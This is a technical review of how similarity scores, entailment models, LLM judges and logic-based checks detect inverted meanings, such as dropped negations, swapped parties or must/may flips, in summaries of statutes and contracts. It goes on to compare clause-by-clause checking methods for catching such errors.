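
Baral compared all four approaches on *LEXFLIP*, a set of 373 planted edits to sentences from Quebec's Automobile Insurance Act and Highway Safety Code. Most of the edits change who is bound, what a rule covers, how much is at stake or when it applies. The edited sentences still share most of their words with the originals, with an average token Jaccard similarity of 0.93. A grammar check removed edits that produced faulty French, because a score might otherwise react to the errors rather than to the change in meaning.

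Each score compared the original sentence with itself, with its edited version and with an unrelated sentence from the same statutes. Baral then calculated the margin fraction, which is the share of a score's range between identical and unrelated texts that it spends on the edit:

margin fraction = (identical − edited) / (identical − unrelated)

The margin fraction is 1 when a reversed rule scores the same as an unrelated sentence, and 0 when the reversal doesn't change the score. For bidirectional entailment, it is (0.784 − 0.265) / (0.784 − 0.010) = 0.67. For one version of BERTScore, it is (1.000 − 0.982) / (1.000 − 0.193) = 0.02.

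| Score | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment in both directions | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| Entailment from edited to original | 0.784 | 0.432 | 0.042 | 0.473 |
| Entailment from original to edited | 0.784 | 0.469 | 0.043 | 0.424 |
| LLM judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Token Jaccard | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| LaBSE, a sentence embedding | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
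| BERTScore | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
| Difference in length | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.011 |

The seven embedding and BERTScore versions in the study all had margin fractions between 0.022 and 0.039. They did worse than token Jaccard, probably because token Jaccard treats *doit* ("must") and *peut* ("may") as completely different words, while an embedding treats them as similar.

*MedMeta* (2026) found the same weakness in medical text. Models wrote conclusions for medical reviews from either the correct evidence or a negated version of it. The average BERTScore differed by no more than 0.01 between the two, and four of the six model setups scored slightly higher with the negated evidence.

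Many of the edits leave entailment intact in one direction, so it helps to check both. A duty entails permission, so changing *doit* ("must") to *peut* ("may") should not lower the entailment score from original to edited, and changing *peut* to *doit* should not lower the score from edited to original. Bidirectional entailment takes the lower of the two scores, so it can catch both changes.

Researchers who design scores for legal text often require a sentence paired with itself to get the maximum score. The entailment model would fail this test, since it gave identical sentences an average entailment probability of only 0.78 and reached 0.99 for just 1.3 percent of them. Baral argues that the requirement would rule out the score that reacts most to a change in the law. Still, a sentence always entails itself, so these probabilities are too low, and the model may make similar mistakes with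 faithful paraphrases.

Choosing a score by how well it matches human ratings can also mislead developers. Baral compared the scores with the ratings that five law students gave to Beauchemin and colleagues' 297 simplified insurance clauses. The average rating correlated more strongly with the difference in length between the original and simplified clauses (0.64) than with bidirectional entailment (0.40) or any of the similarity scores (at most 0.48).

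Length did well because the students deducted a point for each error, and the most common error was an omission, which makes a text shorter. But length had the smallest margin fraction of any score, since replacing "must" with "may" hardly changes the length of a sentence.

### Dropped negations and swapped parties

Results also varied by type of edit. The next table shows the margin fraction for eight of the types, averaged over all 13 scores in the study.

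| Edit | Sentences | Average margin fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Drop *ne … pas* ("not") | 21 | 0.333 |
| Swap "before" and "after" | 9 | 0.272 |
| Multiply an amount by ten | 21 | 0.256 |
| Change "must" to "may" | 82 | 0.241 |
| Change "may" to "must" | 111 | 0.167 |
| Change "all" to "some" | 42 | 0.153 |
| Swap "and" and "or" | 53 | 0.069 |
| Swap "insurer" and "insured" | 14 | 0.035 |

These averages understate how well the better scores perform, because nine of the 13 scores measure overlap, similarity or length and reacted little to the edits overall. If those nine reacted just as little to a dropped negation, the three entailment scores and the judge must have had an average margin fraction of about 1 on these sentences, meaning that a missing "not" affected them about as much as an unrelated sentence did.

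The same arithmetic gives a much worse result for swapped parties. The thirteen scores' margin fractions average 0.035, so they total about 0.46. None of the nine weaker scores can have a negative margin fraction, since each gives identical sentences its maximum. The other four, the entailment scores and the judge, therefore averaged at most about 0.11, so even the scores that react to a missing "not" largely failed to detect that insurer and insured had been swapped.

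Fourteen sentences are too few for a precise estimate, and *assureur* and *assuré* look unusually alike. But *Diagnosing and Repairing Factual Errors in RAG under Budget Constraints* (2026), which studies systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, also warns that entailment models can miss swapped roles. In an indemnity clause, they could miss a change in who pays.

### Faithful paraphrases and false alarms

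The bidirectional entailment model ranked the identical pair above the edited pair for 93.3 percent of the LEXFLIP sentences, but it wouldn't necessarily catch 93.3 percent of reversals. The seven embedding and BERTScore versions ranked every pair correctly because they always give their top score to a sentence compared with itself.

Someone checking a real summary has no identical pair to compare it with. They have only one score per sentence and need a threshold below which they send the sentence to a reviewer. A good threshold would separate reversals from faithful paraphrases, but LEXFLIP contains no paraphrases. Baral acknowledges this gap and notes that the edits resemble the contrasts in entailment models' training data, so the models may be reacting to a familiar pattern rather than to the legal change.

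The margin fraction is also an average. A result of 0.67 could mean that every edit moved the score two-thirds of the way towards that of an unrelated sentence, or that two-thirds of the edits moved it all the way and the rest hardly moved it. In the second case, no threshold would catch the remaining third without also rejecting many faithful sentences.

*MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) had already included paraphrases in a similar test. It paired each sentence with a paraphrase and with a near copy containing an error, such as an added "not" or a wrong number. A score passed if it was higher for the paraphrase. The table shows how often each score passed on content errors in English, where guessing would give 50 percent.

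| Score | Paraphrase ranked higher |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 27% |
| ROUGE | 29% |
| BERTScore | 61% |
| BLEURT, trained on human ratings | 80% |
| Entailment model based on RoBERTa | 92% |
| Entailment model based on DeBERTa | 92% |

BLEU and ROUGE did worse than guessing because the near copies with reversed meanings shared more words with the original than the faithful paraphrases did. In one example, COMET, another score trained on human ratings, gave 1.067 to a faithful paraphrase and 1.086 to a copy with an added "not". The RoBERTa entailment model gave the paraphrase 0.974 and the copy with "not" 0.044.

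These results support using entailment models to detect negation, but the test had no edits that swapped the participants in a relation. The entailment models were also poor at detecting typing errors, and they matched human ratings of individual translations less closely than BERTScore did. They are more useful for detecting contradictions than for measuring overall quality.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a program meant to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The program rejected a rewrite only if its embedding similarity to the original fell below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it accepted all of them.

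One original instruction was "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness." Changing "Withhold" to "Administer" produced a similarity score of 0.96. No rewrite that changed the meaning scored below 0.83, so the program's threshold could not have caught any of them. Raising it would not have helped much, since the faithful rewrites had similar scores, from 0.87 to 0.99.

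The program did worst on changes from "must" to "should" and on altered quantities. It did better on negation, but even there its scores separated reversals from faithful rewrites no better than chance.

Frias also tested an entailment model, measuring the probability that it would score a faithful rewrite better than one that changed the meaning. Guessing would give 0.5. The probability was 0.83 on texts Frias's project had produced, but only 0.53 on separately written texts.

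That second set had 30 altered and 10 faithful rewrites, and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71. The upper end is below the 92 percent in Chen and Eger's test, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Chen and Eger always compared a paraphrase and an altered copy of the same sentence, while Frias's measure compares rewrites of different instructions. Using one threshold for many different clauses is closer to Frias's task.

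Embeddings may still contain useful information about polarity. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had the same word overlap, the two best embedding setups scored between 0.79 and 0.90. That fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that models represent negation separately from the rest of a sentence.

A reversal usually keeps most of the original words, while a faithful rewrite replaces many of them. In Frias's texts, the average token overlap (Jaccard) was 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. The best threshold changed with the amount of overlap, so no single threshold worked well for both close copies and loose paraphrases.

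### What an LLM judge has to look for

An LLM judge can follow specific instructions to look for inversions, but under a general grading scheme, its score may not reveal the ones it finds. Baral's judge, a DeepSeek model, used the law students' scheme, which starts at ten and deducts one point per error. It gave identical sentences an average of 10.00 and unrelated ones 1.06, so it would pass the usual tests. But it still gave sentences whose legal effect had changed an average of 6.69, since a reversal may count as only one error.

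Changing the prompt had a large effect on the judge's margin fraction. It was 0.421 with a prompt that closely followed the students' scheme and 0.687 with a simple instruction that left out the scheme's list of error types. Repeating the test with the same prompt changed the result by only 0.002. With the simple instruction, the same model reached the level of bidirectional entailment.

The judge also penalized modality flips much more heavily in one direction. Its average score was 4.72 when "may" replaced "must", but 8.02 when "must" replaced "may". Baral concludes that it was grading how serious the change was rather than whether the two rules were equivalent. If a contract says a landlord "may" renew the lease and the summary says the landlord "must", a score of 8 would give the tenant little warning of the error.

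*LEXFLIP* used only one judge model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven and included harmless edits to measure false alarms. The judges assessed whether a claim went further than its evidence. Some edits made a claim stronger, for example by removing a condition or the word "may", while others changed only the formatting, tone or order. Three people checked which edits changed the meaning.

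The researchers set each judge's threshold so that its verdict stayed the same for at least 90 percent of the harmless edits. At these thresholds, the judges changed their verdicts for an average of only 32 percent of the edits that altered the meaning. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict for 56 percent.

| Change to the claim | Average share detected |
|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "all" | 45% |
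| Extension to another field | 45% |
| Removed condition | 38% |
| Added intensifier, such as "substantially" | 24% |
| Removed hedge, such as "may" | 21% |

Removing a condition is the edit closest to an error in a contract, where it could turn a limited permission into a general one. But none of the edits reversed a claim or swapped the participants, and a judge might find a missing "not" much easier to spot. All seven judges were also fairly small or cheap models, so the results may understate what the strongest models can do.

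Judges can do much better when given a narrow question. Habib and colleagues asked a model only whether a source sentence stated a given rule, and this check caught every planted swap of permission and prohibition. The texts were short and the decision was yes or no, whereas an overall grade combines inversions with any other errors.

A judge's own knowledge can also interfere with a comparison. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested thirteen judges, including GPT-5, by replacing the reference answers with ones that conflicted with the judges' knowledge, and it attributes the resulting failures to that knowledge. A judge might likewise approve a summary in which the supplier indemnifies the customer, as is usual, when the contract requires the customer to indemnify the supplier.

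None of these studies measures how well the leading models of late 2026 detect swapped parties when they act as judges. The weak results for "insurer" and "insured" come from one DeepSeek model and one family of entailment models, so newer judges may do much better.

### Long documents and real errors

Most of the tests above compare one sentence with another. A contract or judgment may run to hundreds of sentences, so scoring also requires finding the relevant passage. When Chen and Eger's two entailment models compared news summaries with whole articles, they ranked the correct summary above the altered one in 72 and 63 percent of cases, down from 92 percent for single sentences in English. They reached 87 and 89 percent on a separate set of real errors in summaries, but that set covered many kinds of factual error.

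Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) studied false alarms in long documents in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*. They had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in seven ways meant to preserve the facts, then compared six scores before and after. The table shows three versions of 351 summaries of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights.

| Score | Original | Paraphrased | Negated |
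|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The "negated" summaries were supposed to use double negatives that kept the original meaning, such as "not inexpensive" for "expensive". Mujahid and colleagues interpret the results as serious false alarms by MiniCheck and UniEval, which is correct if the summaries did keep that meaning.

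However, GPT-4o did not always preserve the meaning. In one published example from a set of scientific summaries, it changed neural networks that "learn from observations" into ones that "do not learn from observations". An entailment model also classified 56 percent of the sentences in the negated legal summaries as contradicting the original, compared with at most 3 percent for any other kind of rewrite. The researchers say this is expected when a model checks negated sentences one at a time, but they did not have people check the rewrites.

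If many of the negated summaries did reverse the facts, a good detector should score them much lower, as MiniCheck and UniEval did. Both scores barely changed or rose slightly for paraphrases. AlignScore looks poor either way, because it gave paraphrased and negated summaries the same average score. It either marked down faithful paraphrases or failed to distinguish them from reversals.

Averaging sentence scores over a whole summary can hide an inversion, even when the metric works well on single sentences. GPT-4o added negations throughout the text, but a real summary might have just one reversed sentence. If that sentence's score fell from 0.84 to 0.40 in a 20-sentence summary, the average would drop by only 0.02.

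A score can also miss a reversal because of how it selects evidence. For most of the scores, Mujahid and colleagues found the source passages most similar to each summary sentence, scored the sentence against each passage, and kept the highest result. A summary that wrongly exempts a small grocer from registering could score well against a general exemption for small shops, and a later passage excluding food shops from that exemption would not lower the score. *eTracer* (2026) identifies a related problem with entailment models, which judge polarity only between isolated pairs of sentences.

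BN, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, tested whether scores that detect planted errors also detect real ones, using transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. They planted errors by removing facts from a transcript but leaving them in the summary. To identify real errors, clinical scribes annotated summaries written by four language models. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the number of errors.

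| Method | Planted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| AlignScore | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| FENICE, which checks individual claims by entailment | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| LLM asked to count unsupported facts | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| LLM extracts facts, then compares them | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| LLM extracts facts, then embeddings compare them | 0.42 | 0.37 |

FENICE had the highest correlation with planted errors but almost none with real ones. Comparing facts extracted from both the transcript and the summary worked best on real errors, but its correlation of 0.37 is still too weak for a reliable warning about a single note.

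The study did not count inversions separately, and its planted errors were unsupported facts, not reversed ones. That matters for the last method in the table, which treats a summary fact as supported if its embedding similarity to a transcript fact is at least 0.75. Frias's "withhold" and "administer" instructions had a similarity of 0.96, so a method like this could find many invented facts and still accept "The patient denies chest pain" as a match for "The patient reports chest pain".

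## How can a document be checked so that inversions are caught?

A check for inversions has to go clause by clause, because one reversed sentence barely changes the average score of a long summary. It also has to cover the details an inversion can change: who is bound, to whom, how strongly and when. A checker can extract these details from the original and the model's version and compare them, ask questions whose answers an inversion would change, or translate the rule into formal logic. A person can also compare the words that matter. The evidence for these methods is mostly indirect, because hardly any of it comes from inverted contracts.

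### Field-by-field comparison

Most clauses fit a short form: who, must or may or must not, does what, to whom, unless what. The check has four steps:

1. Pair each sentence of the summary with the clause it restates.
2. Fill in the form for the source clause without looking at the summary.
3. Fill in the form for the summary sentence without looking at the source.
4. Compare the two forms and send any mismatch to a person.

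The two extractions should be run separately because a model that sees both texts can carry an answer over from one to the other. Party names and words that state duties should match exactly, since "must" and "may" get similarity scores close to those of synonyms.

The table applies the form to the supplier clause and two inverted summaries.

| Field | Source clause | Parties swapped | "Not" dropped |
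|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Supplier | **Customer** | Supplier |
| Must, may, must not or need not | Need not | Need not | **Must** |
| Does what | Pay for indirect loss | Pay for indirect loss | Pay for indirect loss |
| To whom | Customer | **Supplier** | Customer |
| Unless what | Supplier was grossly negligent | **Customer** was grossly negligent | Supplier was grossly negligent |

The form needs the option "need not" because "shall not be liable" frees the Supplier from a duty without forbidding it to pay. If the only options were "must", "may" and "must not", an extractor would have to pick a wrong one.

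A faithful paraphrase can also raise a false alarm. "The Supplier shall be liable to the Customer for indirect loss only if the Supplier was grossly negligent" excludes the same liability as the original, but two of its fields differ. One remedy is to record the result for each case, which here is that the Supplier is not liable after an ordinary mistake and is not protected after gross negligence.

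No published study appears to have tested this procedure on inverted contract clauses. The closest result comes from Habib and colleagues, whose check on access rules caught every planted swap of permission and prohibition. But extraction can introduce its own errors, as it seems to have done when GPT-4 wrote consultation notes from extracted facts.

The field that records duty or permission is a known weak point. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) used a small model, Mistral 7B, to classify 443 rules of the Asian Institute of Technology as duties, permissions or prohibitions. The model got 86.9 percent right but labelled 22 of the 75 permissions as duties. On 200 clauses from leases, it recognised almost no permissions, scoring 0.038 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Leases often grant permission with phrases such as "Tenant shall be entitled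 to", and the model treated "shall" as a sign of duty.

An extraction error can hide an inversion. Suppose a lease says "The Tenant shall be entitled to renew" and the summary says "The Tenant must renew". An extractor that treats "shall" as an obligation would record "must" for both and find no mismatch. If the summary correctly said "may renew", the same extractor would raise a false alarm.

### Opposite questions

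Another way to expose an inversion is to ask a model two questions that should normally have different answers, such as "Must the Supplier pay the Customer?" and "Must the Customer pay the Supplier?" If the model answers yes to both, either each party owes the other money or the model has confused their roles, so a person should check the clause.

The checker has to ask the same questions about the source and the summary separately, then compare the answers. Consistent answers about the summary alone do not show that it is right, because a summary that swaps the parties can still be clear. A model that reads it well will answer questions about it consistently but wrongly.

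Four questions are enough to tell the supplier clause apart from its three inverted versions. "Protect" here means that the clause itself rules out a claim for indirect loss.

| Question | Source | Parties swapped | "Not" dropped | "Unless" changed to "if" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the clause protect the Supplier after its own ordinary mistake? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does it protect the Customer after its own ordinary mistake? | No | Yes | No | No |
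| Does it protect the Supplier after its own gross negligence? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it make the Supplier liable after an ordinary mistake? | No | No | Yes | No |

This procedure also seems not to have been tested directly on inverted summaries. Models often repeat their answer when a question is negated, so it is safer to ask "Does the clause protect the Supplier?" than "Is the Supplier not liable?" The questions should include some whose correct answer is yes and some whose correct answer is no, because some models favour one of the two.

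Repeating a question adds little, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, as Zhang and colleagues found. The questions also only help catch errors in the points they cover. For example, none of the four in the table would reveal that a summary had changed "indirect loss" to "any loss".

### Translation into logic

A checker can also translate both texts into logical formulas. The supplier clause becomes "if the Supplier was not grossly negligent, it is not liable for indirect loss." The table shows which situations each version rules out when "unless" is read only as "if not."

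| Supplier grossly negligent? | Supplier liable? | Source | "Not" dropped | "Unless" changed to "if" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Possible | Ruled out | Possible |
| No | Yes | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Yes | No | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Yes | Yes | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |

A solver is a program that works out whether formulas can be true together. It searches for a situation that one version allows and the other rules out, and if it finds none, the two are equivalent. For the summary without "not", it could return the case of a Supplier that made an ordinary mistake and is liable. A lawyer can check that case against the contract without reading any logic. The version with swapped parties concerns the Customer's liability, so it rules out none of these four situations. The solver can detect the swap only if the formulas keep the two parties' liabilities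 separate.

Regulations often need a richer logic, because one rule can override another. In defeasible deontic logic, each rule sets out a duty, a permission or a prohibition under certain conditions, and a ranking determines which rule applies when two conflict. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) had several models translate part of an Australian telecoms code into this logic and compared the results with 52 rules written by experts.

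The models labelled every duty, permission and prohibition correctly in the comparison, but did worse on conditions. Of GPT-4o's 47 rules, 42 had the same conclusion as an expert rule, but only 32 also had the same conditions. Of o3's 57 rules, 44 had the same conclusion and 36 also had the same conditions.

Some of these mismatches are not errors, because the scoring allowed each expert rule to match only one of the model's rules, even when several of them together meant the same thing. Experts also disagree with each other. In an earlier experiment that Horner and colleagues cite, three experienced coders formalised the same Australian copyright provisions. Even after they agreed on terms, only 26 to 53 percent of their rules matched in meaning.

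In one of the paper's examples, the code lets a company close a complaint only with the customer's consent or after complying with certain clauses. The formal translation stated each permission correctly but left out the general rule against closing complaints, so nothing in it forbade the company to close one without meeting either condition.

Kaewsawee and colleagues obtained a well-formed formula for only 79.2 percent of their rules, and most of the rules that failed were long compound sentences or contained bulleted lists.

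#### Tax law

*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) compared models that answered tax questions directly with models that translated the facts of a case into Prolog, a logic programming language. People had already coded the tax rules, so the study tested only the translation of cases.

On yes-or-no questions that involved calculation, GPT-5 scored 98 percent when answering directly and 95 percent with Prolog. When the numbers in both the rules and the cases were changed, its direct score fell to 73 percent, while its Prolog score stayed at 95. The researchers suggest that the models had partly memorised the original test. The new questions may also have been harder, because the false amounts differed from the true ones by only 1 to 5 percent.

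On questions that needed no calculation, such as whether someone counts as a dependent, all 12 models instead did better by answering directly. GPT-5 scored 90 percent that way and 81 percent through Prolog. These questions are closer to deciding who owes what to whom. None of the altered rules reversed a condition or swapped the parties, so the study supports using logic to apply thresholds but provides little evidence about detecting inversions.

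#### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a logic-based check for chatbots that answer questions about company policies. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works:

1. A language model translates the policy into formal rules, which the company can inspect and correct.
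2. For each chatbot answer, three models separately translate the question and answer into a premise and a conclusion.
3. A solver compares the three translations and tests whether the conclusion follows from the rules.
4. In its strictest setting, the system approves the answer only if all three translations agree and the conclusion follows.

The researchers tested the system on 563 answers about policy documents. They made 112 of the answers wrong by methods such as flipping yes to no, and another 56 by removing a condition. These planted errors roughly resemble inversions. Over three runs, the system approved 10 of 558 wrong answers, or 1.8 percent. The paper doesn't divide those ten by type, but even if all of them came from the group of 112, the system would have approved 3 percent of that group over the three runs.

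It managed this partly by approving few answers, including only 14.9 percent of the correct ones. AWS promises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses in its product announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). The paper's figure above 99 percent is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a system that approved nothing would score 100 percent. Ordinary accuracy on this test was 42.4 percent.

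In a small case study of Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human corrections to the formal rules raised the number of correct answers the system approved from 11 to 20 out of 44, and reduced the number of wrong answers it approved from two to none out of 18. Many of the corrections concerned exceptions. For example, the policy says early on that passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, but later lists exceptions, such as for passengers denied boarding. The first translation had missed the link between the rule and its exceptions.

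### Why a prover cannot repair a wrong translation

A prover or solver works only on the formulas it receives. If a translation renders the supplier clause as "not liable if grossly negligent", the prover will correctly deduce that gross negligence protects the Supplier, which is the opposite of what the contract says. Worse, if the summary has changed "unless" to "if" and the translator makes the same change when reading the source, the two formulas will match and the solver will report that the inverted summary is equivalent.

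A wrong formula can also produce the same verdict as the right one. If the metformin rule is mistranslated as "above 30" instead of "below 30", a solver checking whether the rule could exclude any patient will return yes in both cases. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that a check would score a correct translation above an incorrect one with the same verdict, so guessing gives 0.5.

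| Check | Score |
|---|---|
| Solver's verdict alone | 0.500 |
| Translation back into English | 0.578 |
| Agreement among five translations | 0.863 |
| Model trained to recognise correct translations | 0.961 |

The back-translation score comes from a smaller set of examples than the others. The first result follows from the set-up, since a verdict that is the same for both translations cannot tell them apart. The trained model did well because it compared the formula with the original text. It scored between 0.64 and 0.96 on six unfamiliar kinds of logic problem, so it would need to be tested again on contracts.

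### Operative words, compared by a person

A person can check a clause without any of this machinery by comparing only its operative words:

1. Mark the parties, the words of duty or permission, the negatives, the condition words and the numbers in the source.
2. Put the matching summary sentence directly underneath and mark the same things.
3. Check each pair, and work through the possible cases wherever a negative or condition word has changed.

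In the supplier clause, the reviewer marks "Supplier", "shall not be liable", "to the Customer", "unless" and "the Supplier was grossly negligent". Comparing these words with their counterparts in the summary makes swapped parties or a missing "not" easy to see. If the summary says "liable only if", both the negative and the condition word have changed, so the reviewer has to consider an ordinary mistake and gross negligence separately to see that the meaning is the same.

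Checking a document clause by clause is slower than reading a summary but much faster than a full legal review. At 30 seconds per clause, 300 clauses would take two and a half hours.

No study appears to have tested exactly this procedure. The nearest evidence concerns access policies for cloud systems. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that gives reviewers a precise description of the requests a policy allows. The tool raised people's accuracy from 39 to 93 percent on the hardest part of a task about reviewing policy changes. The description came from a formal analysis, not from highlighted words, but the result suggests that reviewers do much better when they can see exactly who may do what.

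The procedure will miss negatives that were not marked, such as "other than" or "excludes". It will also miss an exception in another part of the document, like the one that brings small grocers back under a registration rule. A reviewer who has passed 200 clauses without finding an error may read the rest less closely.

### Self-review, second models and round trips

Having the model check its own work would be cheaper, but a model can approve an answer without it being right. An and colleagues tested a version of this by having Claude Sonnet 3.7 revise answers until a judge approved them. When Sonnet 3.7 was also the judge, approvals rose from 42 percent to 94.6 percent after one revision and 99.8 percent after up to ten. But a stricter check, which required three model judgements to agree, rejected about 44 percent of the final answers. Sonnet 3.7 also approved answers to all 14 questions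 that could not be answered from the documents.

Telling a model to try again doesn't help much. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) gave a model up to three more attempts at each of 500 incorrect translations from English into logic. The model corrected 4.8 percent of them, or 22.8 percent when it was also told what was wrong.

The same study offers the most direct comparison of checks on planted inversions. Clark and Katz altered correct formulas by swapping the participants in a relation, adding or removing a negation, reversing an implication, or making other single changes. They then compared several ways of detecting the changes:

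- A small model, Qwen2.5 7B, judged each formula against the English sentence.
- Three small models from different developers voted on it.
- A round trip translated the formula into English and back into logic, then tested whether the result was equivalent.
- FOL-Proof, the researchers' own program, derived the sentence's possible meanings from a hand-built English grammar and compared the formula with those.

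| Check | Short sentences: correct formulas accepted | Short sentences: errors caught | Long sentences: correct formulas accepted | Long sentences: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 98% | 99% | 50% |
| Vote of three judges | 99% | 61% | 100% | 27% |
| Round trip | 90% | 22% | 1% | 99% |
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The judge caught more errors alone than in a vote with two other models, because those two accepted nearly everything and could outvote it. The round-trip check, which translates a formula into English and back, accepted most errors in short sentences, since a wrong formula can come back unchanged. It rejected almost everything on long sentences.

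FOL-Proof's perfect scores are less impressive than they look. For the short sentences, the researchers altered only formulas the program had already accepted. On the full set of correct formulas, it accepted 78 percent and gave no verdict on the rest. All the sentences were also far more regular than those in a contract. But FOL-Proof doesn't use a language model to reach its verdict, so it is less likely to repeat a language model's mistakes.

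*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested round trips on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife codes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translated each rule into logic, back into English and into logic again. Before any repairs, the two formulas were equivalent for 45 to 67 percent of the rules, depending on the model and the code.

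Exceptions were a recurring problem. When a rule suspended a duty under some condition, the translation back into English could turn the exception into a positive rule, which gave the second formula the opposite meaning. The check flags this mismatch, but the first formula may have been correct. One of the researchers examined 25 rules without knowing which had passed the round trip. Of the 11 that had failed, eight had a faithful first formula and three had a minor error. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 had a faithful first formula and one had a minor error. None of the first formulas was seriously wrong, so the sample can't show whether a round trip would catch a serious error.

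Repairs worked better when a second model looked for the faulty step. When GPT-5.2 checked its own round trips, 83 percent of traffic rules and 79 percent of wildlife rules ended with equivalent formulas. When Claude looked for the faulty step and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the figures were 91 and 95 percent. This evidence for using a second model is weakened by the instructions GPT-5.2 was given. It picked the first step as faulty nearly every time, largely because it had been told to check that step first. When the researchers removed the ordering, it picked the first step in only 9 to 16 percent of cases.

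### Expected results for a 300-clause contract

None of these studies gives a reliable detection rate for inversions in contracts, but an example with assumed figures can illustrate what a good check could achieve. Suppose a summary restates 300 clauses and inverts 1 in 200 of them, close to the rate of negation errors per sentence in GPT-4's consultation notes. Suppose also that the check catches 90 percent of inversions and wrongly flags 5 percent of correct clauses.

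| | Calculation | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted clauses | 300 × 0.005 | 1.5 |
| Inversions caught | 1.5 × 0.90 | 1.35 |
| Inversions missed | 1.5 × 0.10 | 0.15 |
| False alarms | 298.5 × 0.05 | 14.9 |

The reviewer would see about 16 flagged clauses, of which only one or two (about 1 in 12) would be inverted, even though the check classifies about 95 percent of clauses correctly. Reading 16 clauses closely is still far less work than reading 300.

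These are averages over many summaries. If errors occur independently, about 78 percent of such summaries contain at least one inversion before the check. If the reviewer also corrects every inversion the check flags, about 14 percent still contain one afterwards.

### When two checks miss the same errors

A second check could reduce the number of missed inversions. Suppose each of two checks misses 20 percent of inversions, and a person reviews every clause that either one flags. If the checks' errors are independent, the second misses 20 percent of the inversions that the first missed, so together they miss 4 percent.

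That calculation fails if the same clauses are hard for both checks. If the second check misses 15 of the 20 inversions that the first one missed, the combined rate is 15 percent. If it misses all 20, it adds nothing. For two checks with the same miss rate q, the general formula is:

combined miss rate = q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses, from 0 for independent checks to 1 for checks that always miss the same errors. If q is 20 percent and ρ is 0.5, 12 percent of errors get past both checks, three times as many as if the checks were independent.

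If the same model does both checks, their errors are likely to be highly correlated. A model that tends to read "shall" as a duty, or to assume that the supplier indemnifies the customer, will probably do so whether it is filling in a form or answering questions. Changing the prompt does not remove what the model has learned. Similarly, a model that checks its own summary may misread a clause for the same reason it did the first time.

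An and colleagues' results show that judges' mistakes can be far from independent. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrongly approved 6.3 percent of the incorrect answers. If three judges had that error rate and made independent mistakes, all three would wrongly approve about one incorrect answer in 4,000. When the researchers required three judgements to agree, 5.4 percent of the incorrect answers, or about one in 19, were still wrongly approved.

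Their logic-based system gained more from agreement. Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 4.8 to 1.8 percent, but it also nearly halved the share of correct answers approved. The translations came from different models but relied on the same formal version of the policy. An error in that version could therefore affect all three.

A second check also adds false alarms if either check can flag a clause. If each wrongly flags 5 percent of correct clauses, two independent checks wrongly flag 9.75 percent, or about 29 of the 298.5 correct clauses in the example. Requiring both to flag a clause would reduce the false alarms to about one, but would raise the miss rate from 20 percent with a single check to 36 percent.

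A second check is most useful when it works differently from the first, for example by using a grammar-based program or a person instead of another prompt to the same model. Developers can measure how much the two checks' misses overlap by planting 100 inversions, running both checks and counting how many both miss. If each check misses 20, a count near four suggests that their errors are independent, while a count near 20 means the second check adds almost nothing, at least on planted errors.
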